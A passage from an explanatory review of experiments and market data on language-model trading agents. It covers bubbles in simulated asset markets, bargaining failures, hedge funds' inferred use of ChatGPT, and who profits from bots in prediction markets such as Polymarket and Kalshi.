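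Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in trading agents' prompts. This would be hard to enforce, because a firm can reword its prompts at any time and might earn more than its rivals during a bubble by letting its agents ride it.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock exchange with an order book, dividends and interest. Because language models respond too slowly for continuous trading, the exchange collects orders and matches them at the end of each round. Each agent gets a sentence or two of instructions that make it a value investor, a trend follower, a market maker or a speculator. One speculator divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5%, concluded that the share was worth $28, and offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50 when the last price was $29.

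The agents kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money, and they tried to make money only when instructed to. Whether the market produced a bubble depended on the mix of roles, so a simulation's designer partly determines its outcome by choosing the roles. For example, a market full of optimists will overprice shares whichever language model is used.

Real investors might also write prompts that lose money. A person who loses money by following trends may give up after a few months, but an agent will keep trading the same way until its owner intervenes or the account is empty. Lopez-Lira also warns that if many people use similar prompts and models, their agents could trade alike.

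### Knowing a value and finding a price

Much of the disagreement between these experiments makes sense if valuing an asset and finding a price are different skills. A model can calculate that a share paying 0.70 is worth 14, or that a good signal makes an asset worth 70. But agents in Smith's auction can't calculate the $2.00 price this way, because none of them knows the others' limits. They reach it only if buyers and sellers make concessions at the right moments. GPT-5.4's agents did so too rarely, and Gemini's may have done so too soon.

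But an asset's price can be unreasonable even when traders know its value, as Ouyang and Sui's bubbles show. Paying 16 for a share worth 14 is profitable if somebody will pay 18 in the next round, so an agent also has to predict what other traders will do.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this problem in a market where agents only make forecasts. In each of 50 periods, six agents predict the next price and earn more the closer they are. The software then sets the current price:

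price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The average dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05, or 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so their forecasts are nearly right, and an agent that had correctly valued the asset and forecast 60 would have been far off.

The 15 models in this study behaved very differently. Some kept the price at 60, while others produced bubbles that pushed it above 300. When the researchers mixed models in the same market, identical set-ups could stay calm in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next. This sometimes happened when only a minority of the agents were models that formed bubbles on their own. Henning and colleagues had seen a milder case, with a bubble in one of their three mixed markets.

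The more advanced models priced the asset correctly when they traded among copies of themselves, but began to follow trends when other agents did. Gemini 3 Flash made more money this way, and the market became more volatile. The owner of a profitable trend follower has no incentive to fix this problem. GPT-5.4's agents in the double auction hurt their own results as well as the market, so their owners would have a reason to fix them.

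Language models seem fairly reliable when the right decision depends on the asset, but much less reliable when it depends on other traders. A mixture of models isn't necessarily safer than a single one, although regulators worry most about everyone using the same model.

### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Goldstein argues that AI agents behave the same way in a laboratory as in a real market. This argument holds for Q-learning programs, which see only a few numbers, such as the last price. It is less convincing for language models, which read a description of their situation. Recent models can often recognise a test, and in Ouyang and Sui's experiment the prompt stated that the market was simulated.

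The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these experiments, as Ouyang and Sui acknowledge. This could push prices towards the textbook answer of 14, or it could lead the models to reproduce the bubbles that usually occur in such markets. In the double auction, this exposure seems to have made little difference. Struski and colleagues kept Smith's original price range, so a model trained on descriptions of the experiment could have reproduced the answer of $2.00, but none of the markets settled there.

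Another concern is that the agents weren't playing for real money. Hansen and Lee varied the stated value of the experimental currency from zero to a million pounds per unit, and the models followed their signals in 97% and 95% of decisions. This suggests that low stated stakes don't by themselves make tests with pretend money misleading, and that mentioning large sums in a prompt won't make an agent more careful.

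Some evidence suggests that simulations with language models can reproduce patterns in real prices. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, simulated a market of 1,000 agents that followed fixed rules, then let a small Llama model choose whether some of them bought or sold. With the Llama model, returns tended to be lower after prices had been near their all-time high, as they are for real shares. The market with only fixed rules did not show this pattern. But the researchers gave the Llama-guided agents larger orders to strengthen their influence. Matching one known pattern also doesn't show that a simulation would predict a new one correctly.

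The models' skill at valuing assets probably carries over least well to real markets. In the laboratory, the prompt states the average dividend and the interest rate, and the model can find the asset's value by dividing the first by the second. Nobody knows what a real company will pay out over the next 20 years. Estimating that is most of an analyst's job, and these experiments don't test it.

The weakness at bargaining matters less for shares in large companies, because an agent can accept the best ask. It could matter more where few people trade and there is often no good price to accept, as with many corporate bonds and small cryptocurrencies. If both sides left the bargaining to agents like GPT-5.4's, they could miss trades that would have benefited both.

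## What changes when language models and fast traders share a market

Fast traders and language-model agents mostly try to profit at different moments, but each can affect what the other earns. Suppose a company whose shares trade at $50 publishes its results at 11 a.m. Profits are slightly above forecasts, and page 14 mentions a large new contract. Together, these facts make each share worth $52.

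Fast programs compare the profit figure with the forecasts and buy from anyone still offering shares too cheaply, so the price reaches $50.80 within milliseconds. A language model needs a second or more to read the report. It finds the contract, and its users' buying raises the price to $51.60. Someone who reads the report over lunch can gain at most another 40 cents a share.

The language model's users could also profit from the fast programs' mistakes. If page 14 had instead shown that the profits came from selling a building, the share might have been worth only $49.90, and the model's users could have sold at $50.80.

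These prices are invented, but researchers have measured parts of the sequence separately.

| Trader | Typical reaction time | Profit still available | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast program | Microseconds to milliseconds | Out-of-date quotes and simple figures | Measured directly in London's races |
| Language model | About a second to several minutes | Details that take some reading to understand | Simulated profits at small companies in 2021–2024; none that held up in the S&P 500 in 2026 |
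| Person | Minutes to days | Facts that are not in the document | Mostly inference |

In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) found that the gaps between events in the order book cluster around the exchange's round-trip delay, the time it takes to send a message and get a reply. We would expect this pattern if many fast programs respond to the same update at once.

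Small programs that imitate a language model's reading of the news, like the one Kargarzadeh and colleagues trained, could also take some of the profits that now go to slower readers.

### Orders that are easier to predict

Fast traders already make money by detecting large orders and trading before the rest of each order is filled. If many investors use the same language model, their small orders could look like one large order, which a fast trader could detect from the first few purchases.

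Simulations support the first half of this argument. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, gave 15 agents news about an invented company that was issuing new shares. In the rounds after the announcement, the agents only bought when they all used Mistral's model and only sold when they all used Qwen's. When the agents used a mix of three models, their orders all went the same way in only 4 of 30 runs.

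A mixture of models can still become one-sided, because some may not trade. After a plain announcement of layoffs, Mistral's agents traded at 14% of their opportunities. After a version with added explanation, they traded at 75%, and the whole group went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales. A company's press office could therefore influence which models trade on its news. But in later tests with six other events, adding opinions to the facts made all three models trade less on average. For three of those events, the wording of the opinions affected which models' share of the orders grew, so a fast trader couldn't use a simple rule to predict which models would trade.

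The study used small models in a market with no fast traders. Large standing orders also kept the price almost fixed, so the results can't show how one-sided trading affects prices.

Agents trading real money have also bought the same asset at around the same time. Barton and colleagues report that on March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts on DX Terminal Pro bought the same cryptocurrency token within an hour. All of them used the same Qwen model. However, 93% of all trades on the service took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling, so this hour was unusual. Barton and colleagues don't report whether anyone traded ahead of the agents.

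Bots trade ahead of other people's orders on blockchains, where they can sometimes see an order before it goes through. In a "sandwich" attack, a bot buys just before a customer's purchase and sells just after it. *No Place to Hide* (2026) counts 38,567 such attacks on the Tron blockchain, 77% of them by two bots. The larger of the two bots made about $540,000 before fees.

Bots also seem to follow traders who may have private information. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) points out that anyone can look for suspicious bets on Polymarket, a prediction market that publishes every trade. One account bet on American military action in Iran hours before the strikes of June 2025. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*, copycat bets of $200,000 and $100,000 followed, at least one of them from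 a bot. So fast traders can exploit orders they can see or recognise, but it is still an inference that they do this to language-model agents.

Existing simulations don't fill this gap. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Hashimoto and colleagues included traders who race to react to the language models' orders. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement-learning traders on cryptocurrency prices, but they trained each type separately and assumed that its trades didn't move the price. Noble and colleagues' simulator reproduces the timing of speed races and how prices respond to trades, so it might be a good place to test the two kinds of trader together.

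### Hedge funds that use generative AI

Sheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that professionals profit from language models. They couldn't see which hedge funds used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from the funds' trades.

They had ChatGPT read transcripts of the calls in which companies discuss their results, and answer 14 questions about each company, such as whether it expected its revenue to rise. Each answer became a score from −1 to 1. For each fund and quarter, they then measured how well five ordinary financial variables, including company size and recent returns, explained which holdings the fund had increased or reduced. Finally, they added the ChatGPT scores and measured the improvement:

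reliance on AI = R² with ChatGPT's scores − R² without them

R² is the fraction of the variation in a fund's trades that the variables explain. If the financial variables explain 20% and adding the scores raises this to 50%, the fund's reliance is 0.30. Sheng and colleagues count a fund as an adopter if, according to a statistical test, an improvement as large as the fund's would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

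The test flagged about 3% of funds before 2021, when hardly any could have been using generative AI. After subtracting false positives, the researchers estimate that 21% of hedge funds used it in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024.

A fund whose reliance was at the 75th percentile earned 2% to 4% a year more in abnormal returns than one at the 25th. Abnormal returns are those not explained by a fund's exposure to the market and to common investment styles. The estimate in an earlier draft, from January 2025, was 3% to 5%. Large funds and those that had already hired AI specialists gained most. For other investment companies, such as mutual funds, one measure of abnormal returns improved slightly, but raw returns fell.

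The measure may not distinguish a fund that asks ChatGPT from one whose analysts read the transcripts carefully, because both may make the same trades. The estimate of adoption in 2023 also more than doubled between drafts, from about 18% in the January version. The researchers surveyed 45 funds in 2025, including 33 from their sample, and found a similar rise in use. This makes the general trend more believable, but answers from 33 funds can't confirm the classification of more than 600.

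Another problem is that adding any 14 variables, even random numbers, raises R². For a fund with 60 positions, random numbers would add about 0.24, almost as much as the average reliance of 0.26. The test for adoption corrects for this, but the main analysis of returns uses the uncorrected figure. High reliance may therefore partly reflect how few positions a fund holds, and funds with few positions may have done well after 2022 for other reasons. However, reliance didn't predict returns before mid-2022, as it would have if such funds had always done better.

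The returns also differ from what the funds' clients received, because Sheng and colleagues calculated them from the shares each fund reported at the end of a quarter. This calculation leaves out bets on falling prices, trades within the quarter, and fees.

### Spreads and the cost of research

Language-model users who understand news better than others should increase market makers' losses, at least until market makers catch up. Sheng and colleagues found some evidence of this. In 2022, spreads were wider on shares traded more by funds that relied heavily on language models, and the effect was seven times as strong on days with earnings announcements. By 2024 it had disappeared, perhaps because most hedge funds were using the same tools. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so the early effect must come mostly from funds that used the underlying models directly, or from something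 else that happened that year.

Prices of shares owned by high-reliance funds also reacted more strongly in the first two days after an earnings report and drifted less over the next three months. These prices therefore became more efficient, though this doesn't show that they contained more information before the report.

Language-model agents that trade without useful information are noise traders. Their orders don't hurt market makers, who can quote them narrower spreads. The effect on spreads therefore depends on whether well-informed orders from hedge funds or poorly informed orders from private investors become more common.

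Language models could also bring back some of the research that fast trading discourages, by making it cheaper. In the earlier example, a fund spent $400,000 on research but gained only $350,000 because fast traders bought alongside it. If a language model cut the cost of the research to $250,000, the fund would make $100,000. But suppose other funds use models to reach the same conclusion, and their buying raises the fund's average price from $51.30 to $51.60. The gain on its 500,000 shares would fall to $200,000, and the fund would lose $50,000. Nobody has measured which is larger, the saving on research or the loss from other funds' buying.

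This calculation may differ for facts that a model can't read anywhere. Goldstein describes work in progress on markets shared by people, who have outside sources of information, and algorithms, which are better at learning from prices. He expects people to remain in the market because they know things the algorithms don't. But an algorithm that quickly infers their knowledge from prices could take some of their profit, as fast traders do now.

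### Who makes money in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. Polymarket's public records let researchers see how much each account earns, which is impossible on most stock exchanges.

So far, most of the profit has gone to a few very active accounts. Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, analysed every account active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in total. Bots as a group made $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts, and most bots lost money.

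Joshua Della Vedova, who devised this definition of a bot, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the bots but bought too late. Someone who buys at 90 cents and is right 85% of the time loses 5 cents a contract on average, while a bot that buys at 60 cents and is right 65% of the time gains 5 cents.

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 588 million trades. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders, as market makers do, while unsuccessful ones accepted prices that others had posted.

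Bots also profit from inconsistent prices. If a "yes" contract costs 45 cents and the matching "no" costs 52, buying both guarantees a profit of 3 cents before fees, and the purchases push the two prices back towards a total of $1. But competing for these profits is expensive. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) studied arbitrage bots on three blockchains that send transactions before they know whether there is anything to gain. As in London's speed races, counting only successful attempts makes the business look much better than it is. Including the fees for transactions that achieved nothing reduced the number of profitable bots from 7,774 to 2,454.

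The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of Polymarket accounts are responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer, and that they react as soon as news arrives. One day before companies reported their earnings, Polymarket was right 78% of the time about whether they would beat analysts' forecasts, compared with 62% for analysts. But companies usually beat these forecasts, so it would be useful to know how accurate it would be to always predict a beat.

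*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that 44% of the accounts classed as skilled were still classed that way in later data, which is hard to explain by luck. But the method can't show whether they had inside information. More trading also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) finds that Polymarket had the most volume but the least accurate markets of the platforms it compares in the 2024 American elections.

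None of these studies distinguishes language models from other programs. An account that trades 1,000 times could be running a language model or a short script that does arithmetic.

### Language models against other traders

In tests that identify the language models, the models mostly lose money. *ForecastGym* (2026) had four current models forecast events without seeing the market price, then simulated trades based on where their forecasts differed from that price. When the simulation closed each position at the next checkpoint, the models lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar staked. When it held positions until the outcome was known, they lost 4 to 6 cents, but those results varied too much to rule out a profit.

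Agents on the later service from the makers of DX Terminal Pro made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for human traders. Positions that agents held for less than an hour typically lost 0.15%, while those held for more than a day typically gained 0.23%. This result fits the idea that slow models should avoid competing over short periods. But agents choose when to close a position, so holding every position longer might not have helped.

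Combining a model with a simple program helped more reliably. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by 0.39% per position, but none of the 16 exit rules they tested made the agents profitable overall. Most of these accounts used practice money, so their orders never reached the exchange and no fast trader could have exploited them.

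Language-model agents and fast traders can now trade against each other with real money on Kalshi, a large American prediction market. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade Kalshi's contracts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Kalshi also recruits quantitative trading firms and hedge funds as market makers (Davis-Diver, 2026, *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*). Ordinary users had already lost about half a billion dollars there by July, mostly trading against professionals, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). An agent could help its owner avoid bad bets, but it will be trading against many of the same firms.
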